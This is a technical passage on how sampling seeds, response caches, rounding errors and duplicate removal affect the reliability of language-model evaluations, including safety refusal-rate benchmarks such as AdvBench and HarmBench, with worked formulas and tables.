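SGLang, another open-source program for running language models, has a deterministic mode that makes outputs reproducible at any temperature. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* gives the mode's default sampling seed as 42. An evaluator who turns the mode on and sends the example prompt 100 times without specifying a seed will get the same answer every time. This is intended, and SGLang's test for the mode sends one prompt in batches of varying size and passes only if all the outputs are the same. To get varied responses, users have to send a different seed with each request.

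Asking for 100 samples in one request works in vLLM but not in SGLang's deterministic mode, which Liu and Han report gives all parallel samples of a request the same seed. A proposed fix would give each sample its own seed, but it was still open when they checked in September 2026. For now, the safe option is to send separate requests with different seeds.

### Caches that ignore the repeat number

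A response cache stores a model's outputs so that the evaluator doesn't pay for the same request twice. The software looks up each request by a key built from details such as the model name and the prompt. If the key leaves out the repeat number, all repeats of a prompt share a key, and the cache can return the same stored answer for every repeat at any temperature.

According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect's cache key includes the model's name and address, the prompt, the generation settings, the available tools and the epoch number, which keeps repeats distinct. Users can remove the epoch number by setting `per_epoch` to `False`, and an evaluation with 100 epochs may then contain only one draw.

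Even with the default key, a second run of the same evaluation returns the first run's stored outputs unless they have expired, which takes a week by default. This is useful for testing a new scorer on the same outputs, but it adds no draws. To get new draws, the evaluator can turn off the cache or add a label, such as a run number, to the key. If the model name is an alias that the provider has since pointed to a new version, the stored outputs may also come from the older model, so UK AISI recommends naming the exact version.

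lmms-eval, a framework for evaluating models that take images and other media as input, does not cache random outputs at all. lmms-eval's *Response Cache* explains that any request with a temperature above zero, or for more than one output, always goes to the model. Repeats therefore stay distinct although the key has no repeat number. The disadvantage is that the evaluator pays for every sampled output again on each run, whereas Inspect can reuse them.

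The same page describes an older lmms-eval cache that stores each answer under a key made up of only the task name and test item number. In the documented example, the program reads the cache once before sampling, so all repeats in a first run reach the model. In a later run, every repeat of an item has the same key and gets the same stored answer. The key also omits the temperature, so an evaluator who first runs a task greedily and then raises the temperature to 1 could get the greedy answers back.

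The prompt caching that model providers offer does not make repeated runs return the same draw. It saves the work of processing a long input again, but the model still generates a new output each time.

The following table shows what 100 records of the example prompt are worth under different arrangements.

| How the evaluator gets 100 records | Independent draws | Chance of no full compliance |
|---|---|---|
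| Greedy decoding | none | 100% |
| 100 requests with seed 42 | 1 | 98% |
| One request for 100 samples with seed 42, SGLang in deterministic mode | 1 | 98% |
| One request for 100 samples with seed 42, vLLM | 100 | 13% |
| 10 requests for 10 samples each with seed 42, vLLM | 10 | 82% |
| 5 runs of 20 unseeded requests, vLLM with default engine seed | 20, if the runs recur exactly | 67% |
| 100 requests answered from one cached output | 1 | 98% |
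| 100 requests with different seeds | 100 | 13% |

### Why copies may not look like copies

Rounding errors often make copies differ, so checking for identical texts can miss them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives about 1.0078 if the two small numbers are added first, but exactly 1 if either is added to the 1 first.

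The order in which a model adds numbers can change with the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and with how many requests they process together. This changes token probabilities, usually by too little to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied, their ranking can flip, and all later text then follows from a different token. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the top two tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run, and 46.64% and 46.65% in another.

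Researchers tested four models on five benchmarks with greedy decoding, under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The largest effect was for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In the 16-bit format BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Both figures were zero in the more precise 32-bit format, FP32. The two models that do not write long chains of reasoning varied much less on the same problems, with standard deviations in accuracy below 2 points. On a set of 500 problems, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point.

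Seeded sampling has the same problem. When Liu and Han reran the same prompts with the same seed in vLLM, only 13% of one small model's outputs and 7% of another's were byte-for-byte identical. A search for exact duplicates would have missed about nine in ten copies.

But the underlying random numbers were the same. Liu and Han reconstructed them from the seed and used them to predict, token by token, 24 original outputs from each model. After each mismatch, they returned to the original text. Guessing the model's most probable token each time would have been wrong about two thirds of the time. With the reconstructed numbers, they predicted about 98% of all tokens and at least 97% of those that were not the most probable choice. With numbers from a different seed, they predicted only 4% of those less probable tokens.

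### Why rounding errors cannot replace sampling

A hundred greedy runs on varying hardware may produce many different texts, but they should not be treated as a sample of the model's answers, because rounding errors can change the output only where the top options are almost equally likely. On the example prompt, the opening of a refusal has a probability of 90% and the next most likely opening 8%. No plausible rounding error is large enough to reverse that order, so the model refuses in every run. The wording may vary, but the evaluator will never see the 2% of answers that comply in full.

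For seeded sampling, we can estimate how much variety rounding adds. In vLLM's method, a small error changes the choice only if the two largest ratios p(v)/q(v) are nearly equal. In terms of arrival times, the first token arrives after a time T, which is exponential with rate 1. If that token is v, the further wait for the next one is exponential with rate 1 − p(v). The chance that this wait is shorter than a small fraction d of T is about d(1 − p(v)). Averaging over which token arrives first gives

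chance of a near-tie ≈ d × Σ p(v)(1 − p(v))

The sum is the probability that two independent draws pick different tokens. Rounding errors can therefore produce at most about d times as much disagreement as fresh sampling. If the first token determines the kind of answer, as we assumed for the example prompt, the sum is 18%. Liu and Han found that the leading candidates are sometimes within a few hundredths of each other. With d = 0.03, a copy has at most a 0.6% chance of behaving differently from the original, compared with 18% for a fresh draw. In the case from Yuan and colleagues, the ratio of the two probabilities moved by about 13%, which would still limit that chance to about 2%.

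Real answers can branch at many points, and long reasoning has many more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues' results show that near-ties can change the final answer, so copies may well differ in score as well as wording. However, this variation depends on the hardware and on where the near-ties fall. The behaviour rate depends on the model's probabilities, so averaging over the variation does not give that rate.

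Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when evaluators have the resources, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. As a compromise, they suggest storing the model's weights in BF16 but doing the calculations in FP32. Another solution is batch-invariant computation, which keeps the result for one request from depending on which other requests the GPU is processing. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published code for this in 2025 and reported a slowdown of 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the method and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%.

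Both methods make a reused seed easier to spot, because the copies then come out identical or nearly so, but the copies are still not independent draws. It takes less work to log the seed of every request, along with each sample's position if the request returns several. If 100 records of a prompt used only ten different seeds, they contain at most ten independent draws, however different the texts look.

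### A separate seed for every repeat

Evaluators often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. They can keep results reproducible without getting the same draw each time if they compute the seed for each repeat from the prompt's ID and the repeat number. Anyone who reruns the script will then use the same seeds, but no two repeats of a prompt will share one.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, uses a scheme of this kind to compare reasoning methods on two sets of 150 mathematics questions, with 16 sampled answers per question as the baseline. For each question, the script combines the names of the model, dataset and method with the configuration and the question's index. It then applies SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a random-looking number, always the same one for the same text. The first 32 bits are the base seed, and further calls for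 the same question add fixed offsets to it. In our notation, an evaluator could use

seed(i, j) = first 32 bits of SHA-256(run number, prompt i, repeat j)

These seeds do not depend on the order in which requests reach the server, so an interrupted run can resume where it stopped. An evaluator who has taken 100 repeats can also add another 100 without changing the first set. If the pipeline caches responses, the cache key should include the seed or the repeat number.

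Simple counters are riskier because their ranges can overlap. Suppose an evaluator sends the example prompt in ten requests with seeds 1 to 10 and asks for ten samples each time, and the engine adds 0 to 9 to the request's seed to get a seed for each sample. The 100 outputs then use only seeds 1 to 19. Some seeds occur once and others up to ten times, so the effective sample size is about 15. Liu and Han avoid overlaps by leaving large gaps. Their seed for request i in training round g of experiment number s is 1,000,000s + 100,000g + i, which leaves room for 100,000 requests per round.

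Changing the run number in the formula gives a new, equally reproducible set of draws, so evaluators can check how much a result depends on the seeds. Mirzaei ran each randomised method only once and points out that the confidence intervals therefore do not include the variation that other seeds would produce.

If the hash omits the model's name, as in the formula, every model gets the same random numbers for a given prompt and repeat. This can help when comparing models. Liu and Han note that simulation researchers run two systems on the same random draws to reduce the variance of the comparison. Including the name, as Mirzaei does, makes the models' draws independent.

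Separate seeds do not vary the output if the system does not use them. Some watermarking methods, which mark a model's text so that others can later recognise it, compute the random numbers from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Identical prompts then give identical outputs, as Liu and Han mention. A user who repeated a question would also get the same answer, so the repetition is part of the system and not a fault in the evaluation. The evaluator can still learn more by rewording the prompt, although each rewording is a different prompt with its own behaviour rate.

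The same seed may produce different text on other hardware or in another version of the software, because rounding errors can differ. An evaluator who wants others to be able to check the scores should publish the outputs as well as the seeds.

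## One seed shared by many different prompts

Many evaluations send each prompt only once, which avoids copied draws. The outputs are still related if every request carries the same seed, as happens when vLLM applies one seeded settings object to a whole list of prompts. The answers are then sampled with the same random numbers, and a number that makes a word more likely to be picked in one answer tends to do the same in the others.

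### How one random number affects many answers

In the method Liu and Han describe, vLLM picks the token v with the largest ratio p(v)/q(v), where p(v) is the token's probability and q(v) is an exponential random number. Under a shared seed, q(v) depends only on the seed, the step and the token's position in the vocabulary. Every request therefore has the same q(v) for "Sure" at the first step of the answer, whatever its prompt. Steps count from the first generated token, so this holds even when prompts differ in length.

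Take one token with probability p and suppose its random number is x. In terms of arrival times, the token arrives at time x/p. The other tokens together arrive at rate 1 − p, so the chance that none of them gets there first is

chance of winning = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

To average over x, we multiply by its density exp(−x) and integrate. The product is exp(−x/p), and its integral from zero to infinity is p. Over many seeds, the token therefore wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply. This also means that no test of a single output can reveal that other requests used the same seed. But a run with one seed has only one value of x for each token and step.

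Suppose a token has a probability of 5% in every request and its number x is at the 5% quantile, about 0.051. The token is then chosen with probability exp(−0.051 × 19), or about 38%, nearly eight times its usual rate. At the 1% quantile, it is chosen 83% of the time. At the median, where x is 0.69, the chance is about two in a million. The token is chosen more often than its usual 5% only when x is below 0.158, which happens for about 15% of seeds. A shared seed therefore usually suppresses an uncommon token across the whole run, and occasionally makes it very common.

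These chances are averages over the random numbers of the competing tokens, which the requests also share. What happens in a particular run depends on how similar the prompts' other options are. Suppose an evaluator sends 500 different dangerous requests once each, and all of them behave like the example prompt: the answer opens with "Sure" 2% of the time and then complies in full. With separate seeds, the evaluator should expect ten compliant answers and will usually get between 4 and 16. With one seed, there are two extremes:

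- If all 500 prompts give the same probabilities to the same refusal openings, they all make the same choice. The run contains no compliant answers for 98% of seeds and 500 for the other 2%.
- If every prompt has different refusal openings and only "Sure" is common to all of them, the expected number of compliant answers is 500 × exp(−49x). This is below one for 88% of seeds and above 250 for 1.4% of seeds.

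We can also calculate the correlation in the second case. The variance of the winning chance across seeds is p(1 − p)²/(2 − p), an expression that Liu and Han use in their own analysis. Dividing it by p(1 − p), the variance of a single mark, gives

r = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

For p = 2%, r is about 0.49, so the formula for effective sample size makes the 500 prompts equivalent to about two independent ones. Real correlations should be much lower, because prompts differ in how likely they are to elicit compliance and later tokens can change the kind of answer. But refusals often begin with the same few words, so a safety evaluation is probably closer to these extremes than a set of creative writing tasks would be.

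### Step-locked tokens in real text

Liu and Han measured the effect in 13 open-weight models that had received no further training. For each request, the model continued the opening of a different Wikipedia paragraph. They call a token "step-locked" if it appears at a particular step in at least 8 of 800 outputs and at least four times as often as at other steps. When all requests shared one seed, each model had between 874 and 1,677 step-locked combinations of token and step. With separate seeds, the five models they checked had between 3 and 23.

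For example, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote "in" at step 14 in 262 of 800 outputs, although the rate of "in" at other steps implies about five such outputs. The random number for "in" at that step was at the 0.13% quantile. If the probability of "in" had been 5/800 in every text, our formula would predict about 650 outputs. The real count is lower, presumably because "in" had almost no chance at that point in many texts, and top-p truncation removes such tokens completely.

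Two other models that number their tokens the same way wrote "in" at step 14 in 281 and 268 outputs. Two models that number their tokens differently did so in only one and two outputs, because the favourable random number belonged to another word in their vocabularies.

These shared words also appear at the start of outputs. In five models, 6% to 9% of outputs under one seed began with the same three words as another output, compared with at most 0.3% under separate seeds. The other eight models shared openings at least as often under one seed, one of them in about 26% of outputs.

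Most measures of variety would miss this. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of unique four-word sequences (distinct-4) was 0.98 under one seed and 0.999 under separate seeds. Counts of distinct texts would miss it too. In the audit of the published sampling script, 64 different prompts gave almost as many distinct texts with one seed as with none, but 25% of the seeded outputs shared their first three words with another, compared with 9% of the unseeded ones. Comparing openings across prompts is therefore an easy check, but the evaluator needs a set with separate seeds as a baseline because some overlap is normal, particularly among refusals.

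The problem also depends on the software. Liu and Han note that the generate function in Hugging Face's Transformers library draws random numbers for the whole batch at once and keeps the rows independent, as vLLM does for unseeded requests.

### When a model trains on the outputs

In pipelines that use a model's outputs as training data, a weak correlation between outputs can grow into a collapse of the model itself, as Liu and Han show in their main experiment. In each generation, a model continues 4,200 prompts and a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the outputs. The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those outputs, and the fine-tuned model generates the next round. They compared four ways of assigning seeds. The table shows how distinct-4 changed between the original model and the third generation.

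| Seeds | Shared by all prompts | Reused in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed throughout | yes | yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| A new shared seed each generation | yes | no | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| A fixed seed for each request | no | yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
| A new seed for every request | no | no | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

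Diversity collapses only when all prompts share the seed and every generation reuses it. Training raises the probability of phrases that are common in the training text. If the next generation uses the same random numbers, sampling tends to select the same phrases again, and they appear in more outputs because they are now more probable. In one chain, the meaningless phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 outputs before training, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. It was not in any of the prompts or in any output the untrained model produced with separate seeds.

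Using a new shared seed in each generation mostly prevents this, because the new numbers favour different tokens. But phrases can still spread by chance. When the researchers ran three such chains for eight generations, one phrase reached 15% of outputs in StableLM-3B and another reached 30% in Minitron-4B.

The pattern holds beyond the two models in the table. In seven of the eight models tested, distinct-4 fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 with one seed throughout, but stayed at 0.98 or above with separate seeds. In the eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, it fell very little over three generations even with the reused seed.

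Liu and Han also tested how much of the lost variety came from the model and how much from the sampling. They resampled the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B model from the one-seed chain, this time with a separate seed for each request. Distinct-4 rose from 0.15 to 0.82, so most of the missing variety returned. But the phrase that had filled every output still appeared in 46% of the new outputs. The original model never wrote it under separate seeds, so training had changed the model, and the shared seed exaggerated that change. An evaluator who sampled this model only under the shared seed would see much narrower behaviour than users would.

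Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 removed the effect. Over six generations, the two StableLM models lost variety at about the same slow rate whether the seeds were shared or separate, and ended within 0.02 of each other in distinct-4. The shared seed still produced more matching openings before training (7% and 3.5%, compared with 0.9% and none with separate seeds). Liu and Han suggest that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with a moderate probability in many different texts, so a shared number has less to amplify.

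Even with separate seeds, the outputs of Granite-3.3-2B degenerated into jumbled words by the second generation and loops of brackets and punctuation by the third, when 93% of them contained a long run of symbols. The diversity score, distinct-4, was still 0.996, because the nonsense differed from one output to the next. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, rose from 104 to 669 in two generations, then fell to 319 as the text became more repetitive. Two Qwen models became incoherent more slowly. Outputs with a high diversity score therefore still need to be checked for coherence.

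All the models in these experiments have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the researchers used only Wikipedia prompts and one training recipe. They ran most chains once, although a second seed gave the same contrast between reused and separate seeds in three models. The collapse is far larger than the difference between reruns, so a reused seed can almost certainly cause it. It is less clear whether large models would behave the same way. The initial overlap is also a poor guide to the risk of collapse, because in a mixed experiment with all 13 models, those with the most matching openings at the start tended to keep the most variety.

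### Answers that are right or wrong together

A shared seed can affect an evaluation even if nobody trains on the outputs. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had models answer the same questions in many passes, with one answer to every question in each pass. A model's knowledge does not change between passes, so each question has a fixed chance of a correct answer. If the model tends to get two questions right or wrong together, the cause must be something that the answers in a pass share, such as a seed.

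The test uses only questions that the model gets right in 5% to 95% of passes. It calculates the correlation between every pair of these questions and then the eigenvalues of the resulting table. If n questions all had the same correlation c, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + (n − 1)c. Many weak correlations can therefore add up to a large eigenvalue, even if each one is too small to detect by itself. Chance correlations also push the largest eigenvalue above 1. For a large table of independent answers, it approaches

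limit = (1 + √(questions / passes))²

No eigenvalue exceeded this limit in twelve runs that used a separate seed for each answer. The runs covered five models and three sets of questions, with 30 to 100 passes each. Ali then ran Qwen2.5-7B with one seed for all the questions in a pass, on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Of these, 41 were usable, and with 100 passes the limit was 2.69. Four eigenvalues exceeded it, the largest being 10.00, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.2 in size between all pairs of questions. With separate seeds, the same model's largest eigenvalue was 2.56, just below a limit of 2.74.

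Most of this came from the answer letters. The model replies with A, B, C or D, usually at the same step, so every question in a pass uses the same four random numbers for the letters. If the number for B is very small, the model picks B on many questions. Under the shared seed, the proportions of the four letters varied between passes almost 12 times as much as they would have by chance. With separate seeds, they varied 1.03 times as much.

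The twelve clean runs do not rule out every correlation between questions. In simulations, the test detected a correlated group of nine questions at most a quarter of the time, even with the strongest correlation Ali tried. Also, only one run used a shared seed, on one model and with very short answers. In longer answers, the deciding token may come at a different step for each question, which should weaken the effect.

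### Why the total score can look normal

The shared seed had no visible effect on the number of correct answers per pass, because favouring one letter helps on some questions and hurts on others. The variance of that number was 0.83 times what independent answers would give, well within the range of 0.61 to 1.09 for the twelve runs with separate seeds.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and each letter is the correct answer to 25 of them. On every question, the model picks the correct letter 55% of the time and each wrong letter 15% of the time, so it should get 55 right. Now suppose the random numbers in one pass make the model pick B more often. Accuracy might rise to 85% on the questions where B is correct and fall to 45% on the rest. The expected total is 25 × 0.85 + 75 × 0.45, which is still 55.

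Scores on two questions are positively correlated if the questions have the same correct letter and negatively correlated if they don't. The effective sample size of an average depends on the mean correlation over all pairs, which is close to zero here, so the overall accuracy is about as precise as it would be with separate seeds. But the accuracy on a single topic could be far off if one letter is correct more often there, and any analysis of which questions fail together would be misleading.

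A safety evaluation usually has no such balance. If all 500 prompts are dangerous requests, refusal is always the right response, so a seed that favours refusal openings improves the result on every prompt, and the errors add up instead of cancelling. Some test sets also include harmless requests that the model should answer. A seed that favours refusals then raises the score on the dangerous half and lowers it on the harmless half, so the combined accuracy may hardly change although both refusal rates are too high. Evaluators who use such a set should look at the two rates separately.

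### Other things that prompts may share

Prompts with separate seeds can still be linked. Ali also gave each pass its own set of five worked examples and used that set for every question in the pass. In both models tested, the largest eigenvalue exceeded the limit (4.77 against 3.86, and 11.31 against 6.89). One model, Llama-3-8B, tended to copy the letters of the example answers. Its errors did not fully cancel, and its number of correct answers varied about 1.5 times as much as expected.

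Asking for several answers in one output has a larger effect. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, asked two models to answer a survey for 2,000 people, given each person's background. The models answered for either one person per request or ten in a single output, where each answer could influence later ones. Robinson then compared the correlations between survey answers with those in real data. With ten people per request and a separate seed for each request, the average error rose from 0.183 to 0.278 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.187 to 0.415 for Llama-3.3-70B, mainly because the correlations were too strong.

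Robinson repeated the experiment with the same seed for every request, and the error rose in every run, as it had with separate seeds. The effect of shared text therefore does not depend on a shared seed. It is much less clear what the seed adds, because in both models the shared seed made the increase larger in some repetitions and smaller in others. In Qwen, for example, the increases were 0.144, 0.053 and 0.109 with the shared seed, and 0.103, 0.091 and 0.089 with separate ones.

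A further test confirmed that the earlier answers were a cause. Robinson supplied nine people's answers and had the model write only the tenth person's, keeping the supplied values the same but changing which ones went together. Qwen's new answers had a correlation of 0.96 between body mass index and sitting time when the supplied people with a higher body mass index also sat for longer, and −0.67 when that pairing was reversed. An evaluator who puts ten test questions into one request may create similar links, and the only reliable way to avoid them is to send each question separately.

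### Sharing random numbers between models

Correlated outputs can be useful for comparing models. With separate seeds, one model may beat another on a prompt partly because it had luckier random numbers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues therefore give both models the same numbers, a method they call coupled generation. In the extreme case, a model and an exact copy of it always give the same answer under shared numbers, so the measured difference is zero from the start. With separate seeds, it could take many samples to establish that they are equally good.

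Let R(A, U) be the score of model A on a prompt with random numbers U, and let U′ be a separate set of random numbers. The variance of the difference between two models is then

Var[R(A, U) − R(B, U′)] = Var[R(A, U) − R(B, U)] + 2 Cov[R(A, U), R(B, U)]

The left side is the variance with separate seeds, and the first term on the right is the variance with shared seeds. If the two scores are positively correlated, sharing seeds reduces the variance by twice their covariance. Corvelo Benz and colleagues also state this result for prompts chosen at random, but in that case it is exact only if the covariance is calculated within each prompt and then averaged. Two models tend to agree on which prompts are easy even with separate seeds, so that agreement is not an effect of sharing them.

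Suppose model A complies with the example prompt 2% of the time and model B 5% of the time, and the first token determines whether a model complies or refuses. With separate seeds, the variance of the difference is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.067. With shared numbers and only two possible tokens, B complies whenever A does, because any number small enough for A's 2% is also small enough for B's 5%. The models differ only in the 3% of draws where B alone complies, so the variance is 0.03 × 0.97, or 0.029. The evaluator needs 57% fewer draws to estimate the difference equally well.

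The researchers prove that sharing always reduces the variance in this case of two one-token answers. With more possible answers, they prove it only for models whose probabilities are similar enough. Their experiments are consistent with this. On computer science questions from MMLU, a comparison between Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same error. The reduction was up to 75% for more similar models and essentially zero for very different ones, whose scores were almost uncorrelated.

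The models also need the same vocabulary, because each random number is assigned to a position in the vocabulary. If position 500 is "Sure" in one model and "table" in another, the same number favours unrelated words.

### Shared numbers can change a ranking

Sharing random numbers does not change a model's average score, but it can change how often one model beats another. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and models A and B give the better one with probabilities a and b, where b is larger. With separate random numbers, B wins with probability b(1 − a) and A wins with probability a(1 − b). With shared ones, B wins with probability b − a and A never wins. All other cases are ties.

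Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two equally common prompts. A model's win rate is its average probability of beating each of the other two.

| Model | Better answer on prompt 1 | Better answer on prompt 2 | Win rate, separate seeds | Win rate, shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

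Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with separate seeds, but model 1 ranks first with shared random numbers. These rankings come from exact probabilities, so more samples would not resolve the disagreement. The researchers argue that a model's apparent advantage under separate seeds may therefore come from the randomness rather than the model.

In this example, the two methods rank the models differently because of how the win rate treats ties. B's wins minus A's wins is b − a under either method, so an evaluator who subtracts losses from wins gets the same ranking both times. Average accuracy also gives this ranking, with model 1 at 70%, model 3 at 69.5% and model 2 at 69%. With longer answers whose quality varies by degrees, the two methods may still disagree even after losses are subtracted.

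The practical effect was small in the experiment with real models. Six versions of Llama answered 500 questions from users, ten times each, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer was better. With separate seeds, the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model was clearly ahead. The order of the other four models did not change.

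### Why sharing helps in one case and harms in the other

The two uses of a shared seed have opposite effects because one involves a difference and the other a sum:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

Positive covariance between scores removes shared noise when an evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's, but it increases the noise when the evaluator adds up scores over many prompts to get a behaviour rate.

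The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for models A and B from above, which comply 2% and 5% of the time. We assume that the evaluator sends each model 500 different prompts, once each, and that all the prompts have the same two openings with the same probabilities. This is the worst case for sharing a seed across prompts.

| Seeds | Error in A's compliance rate | Error in the difference between A and B |
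|---|---|---|
| Separate for every prompt and model | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Separate for every prompt, same for both models | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| One for all prompts, separate for each model | 14 | 26 |
| One for all prompts and both models | 14 | 17 |

The true difference is 3 points, so only the first two arrangements can detect it. Sharing seeds between the models reduces the error by about a third in either case, but this is far too little to offset the error added by using one seed across all prompts. The best seed for a comparison depends on the prompt and the repeat but not on the model, as in the hash formula given earlier. The evaluator must then calculate the error from the differences on each prompt, because the usual formula for two independent samples would ignore the correlation and overstate the error.

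If an evaluation uses one seed for all prompts, its ordinary error bars are unreliable because they treat the prompts as independent. An evaluator who has ten such runs, each with a different seed, can estimate the sampling error by dividing the standard deviation of the ten scores by the square root of ten. This estimate is valid on average, but it can fail badly for rare behaviour. In the worst case above, there is an 82% chance that model A refuses all 500 prompts in all ten runs. The estimated compliance rate and its error bar would then both be zero, and the evaluator would have to sample again with a separate seed for each prompt to detect the 2% compliance rate.

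## Removing duplicate prompts and duplicate outputs

Test sets often contain many rewordings of one request, especially when evaluators merge several benchmarks or have a language model write the prompts. Evaluators commonly delete the extra versions before running the evaluation, and some pipelines also use the same algorithms to delete outputs that look alike. Deleting prompts changes what the evaluation measures, which can be reasonable, but deleting outputs destroys the information needed to calculate a behaviour rate.

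### How deduplication works

A deduplication script needs a way to score how similar two texts are, a threshold above which it treats them as copies, and a rule for choosing which copy to keep.

The simplest scripts look for exact matches. They usually convert the text to lowercase and collapse repeated spaces, then delete any text that occurs earlier in the list. This is fast and rarely deletes anything by mistake, but it misses copies that differ by a single word.

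String similarity allows for small differences. SequenceMatcher, in Python's difflib library, finds the longest run of characters that two texts share, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the number of matched characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. All 20 characters of "I can help with that" match characters in "I can't help with that", which has 22, so the similarity is 40/42, or 0.95. The refusals "I can't help with that" and "I'm unable to assist you" score only 0.22. A script that removes duplicates at a threshold of 0.9 would therefore delete one of the two opposite answers but keep both refusals.

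Another option is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words or n-grams that both texts contain by the number that at least one of them contains. The two opposite answers share four words out of six, which gives 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 would keep both. In longer texts, one word affects the score less. Two prompts that each contain 50 distinct words and share 49 of them have a similarity of 49/51, or 0.96, even if the remaining word changes what the prompt asks for.

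Embeddings can catch paraphrases that share no words. The script computes the cosine similarity of every pair of texts and groups pairs whose similarity exceeds the threshold. As with the measures of variety described earlier, this can also group texts that share a topic but contain different requests or behaviour.

Golchin and Wetter (2026) point out in *Intent Laundering* that there is no generally accepted similarity threshold, and a value that suits one embedding model may not suit another. The system described in *SafetyFlow* (2025), which automatically builds safety test sets from collected and generated prompts, treats prompts with a similarity above 0.75 as duplicates. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) instead derives the threshold from the data. Its method plots the cosine distances between all pairs of questions and sets the cut-off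 at the first peak of the curve. When the researchers read a sample of the removed questions, they judged 93% to be similar, 5% borderline and 2% not similar.

The order of the list can also affect which prompts are kept. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.92, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.85. With a threshold of 0.9, a script that compares each prompt with those it has already kept will keep A and C if the order is A, B, C. If B comes first, it keeps only B. A script that links every pair above the threshold and keeps one prompt from each linked cluster will keep one of the three in any order, but long chains of links can put prompts that have little in common into the same cluster.

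Keeping the first copy is easy to reproduce, but it can introduce a bias. If a file lists plain requests first and then versions reworded to get past a model's refusals, this rule always keeps the plain ones. Keeping the prompt nearest the centre of each cluster can also introduce a bias, because the most typical wording may be the least likely to produce unusual behaviour. A random choice avoids both biases. The SMART method deletes a random half of each cluster, so larger clusters still contribute more prompts than smaller ones.

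### Merging AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench and HarmBench are two widely used collections of requests that a model should refuse. Larsen (2026) merged them in *The Instability of Safety* to study how refusals vary between seeds. The script lowercased the text, collapsed spaces and removed near-duplicates at a SequenceMatcher threshold of 0.9, keeping the first occurrence. This left 491 prompts from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, 876 in total.

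Larsen's script removed only 29 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. A different similarity measure would have removed many more. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of AdvBench prompts are near-identical to at least one other at a threshold of 0.95. Every group of duplicates has at least two members, so keeping one prompt per group would delete at least 117 prompts, four times as many as Larsen's script did. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench prompts had a duplicate, compared with just over 6% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 16% in HarmBench.

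The 876 prompts therefore probably still contain many versions of the same requests. The threshold also affects how much each benchmark contributes. AdvBench has more prompts, so it has 56% of the weight in a simple average over the merged set. A stricter rule would delete far more of AdvBench than of HarmBench and move the average towards HarmBench's result, even though the model's answers would be the same.

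### What deleting prompts changes

Deleting duplicate prompts changes how much each request counts towards the behaviour rate B, as in the earlier example with nine rewordings of one request. If evaluators want to know how often users will meet a behaviour, and the prompts are a sample of real traffic, the repeats should stay because they reflect how common each request is. If evaluators want to know what share of different harmful requests the model complies with, each request should count equally, however many times it is reworded.

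Deleting prompts also makes it harder to see how wording affects the model. Suppose a test set contains 100 paraphrases of one request. The model never shows the behaviour on 95 of them and shows it 40% of the time on the other five, so the mean rate is 2%. An evaluator who keeps one paraphrase at random has a 95% chance of keeping one where the rate is zero and a 5% chance of keeping one where it is 40%. The average over many such choices is still 2%, but no single paraphrase has a rate close to that.

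Taking more draws from the remaining paraphrase does not help. The table compares four ways of allocating 100 independent draws for this request. All four are right on average.

| Paraphrases kept at random | Draws of each | Chance that all five triggering ones are gone | Chance that no draw shows the behaviour | Standard error of the rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 1.1 |
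| 50 | 2 | 3% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 58% | 59% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 95% | 95% | 8.8 |

A fixed number of draws is better spread over many wordings than used on one. Golchin and Wetter disagree in the case of the duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, arguing that each group represents a single malicious intent, so the model's response to one member is enough to test its robustness to that intent. This would be right if the model responded to all members alike, but the evaluator cannot know that without testing several of them.

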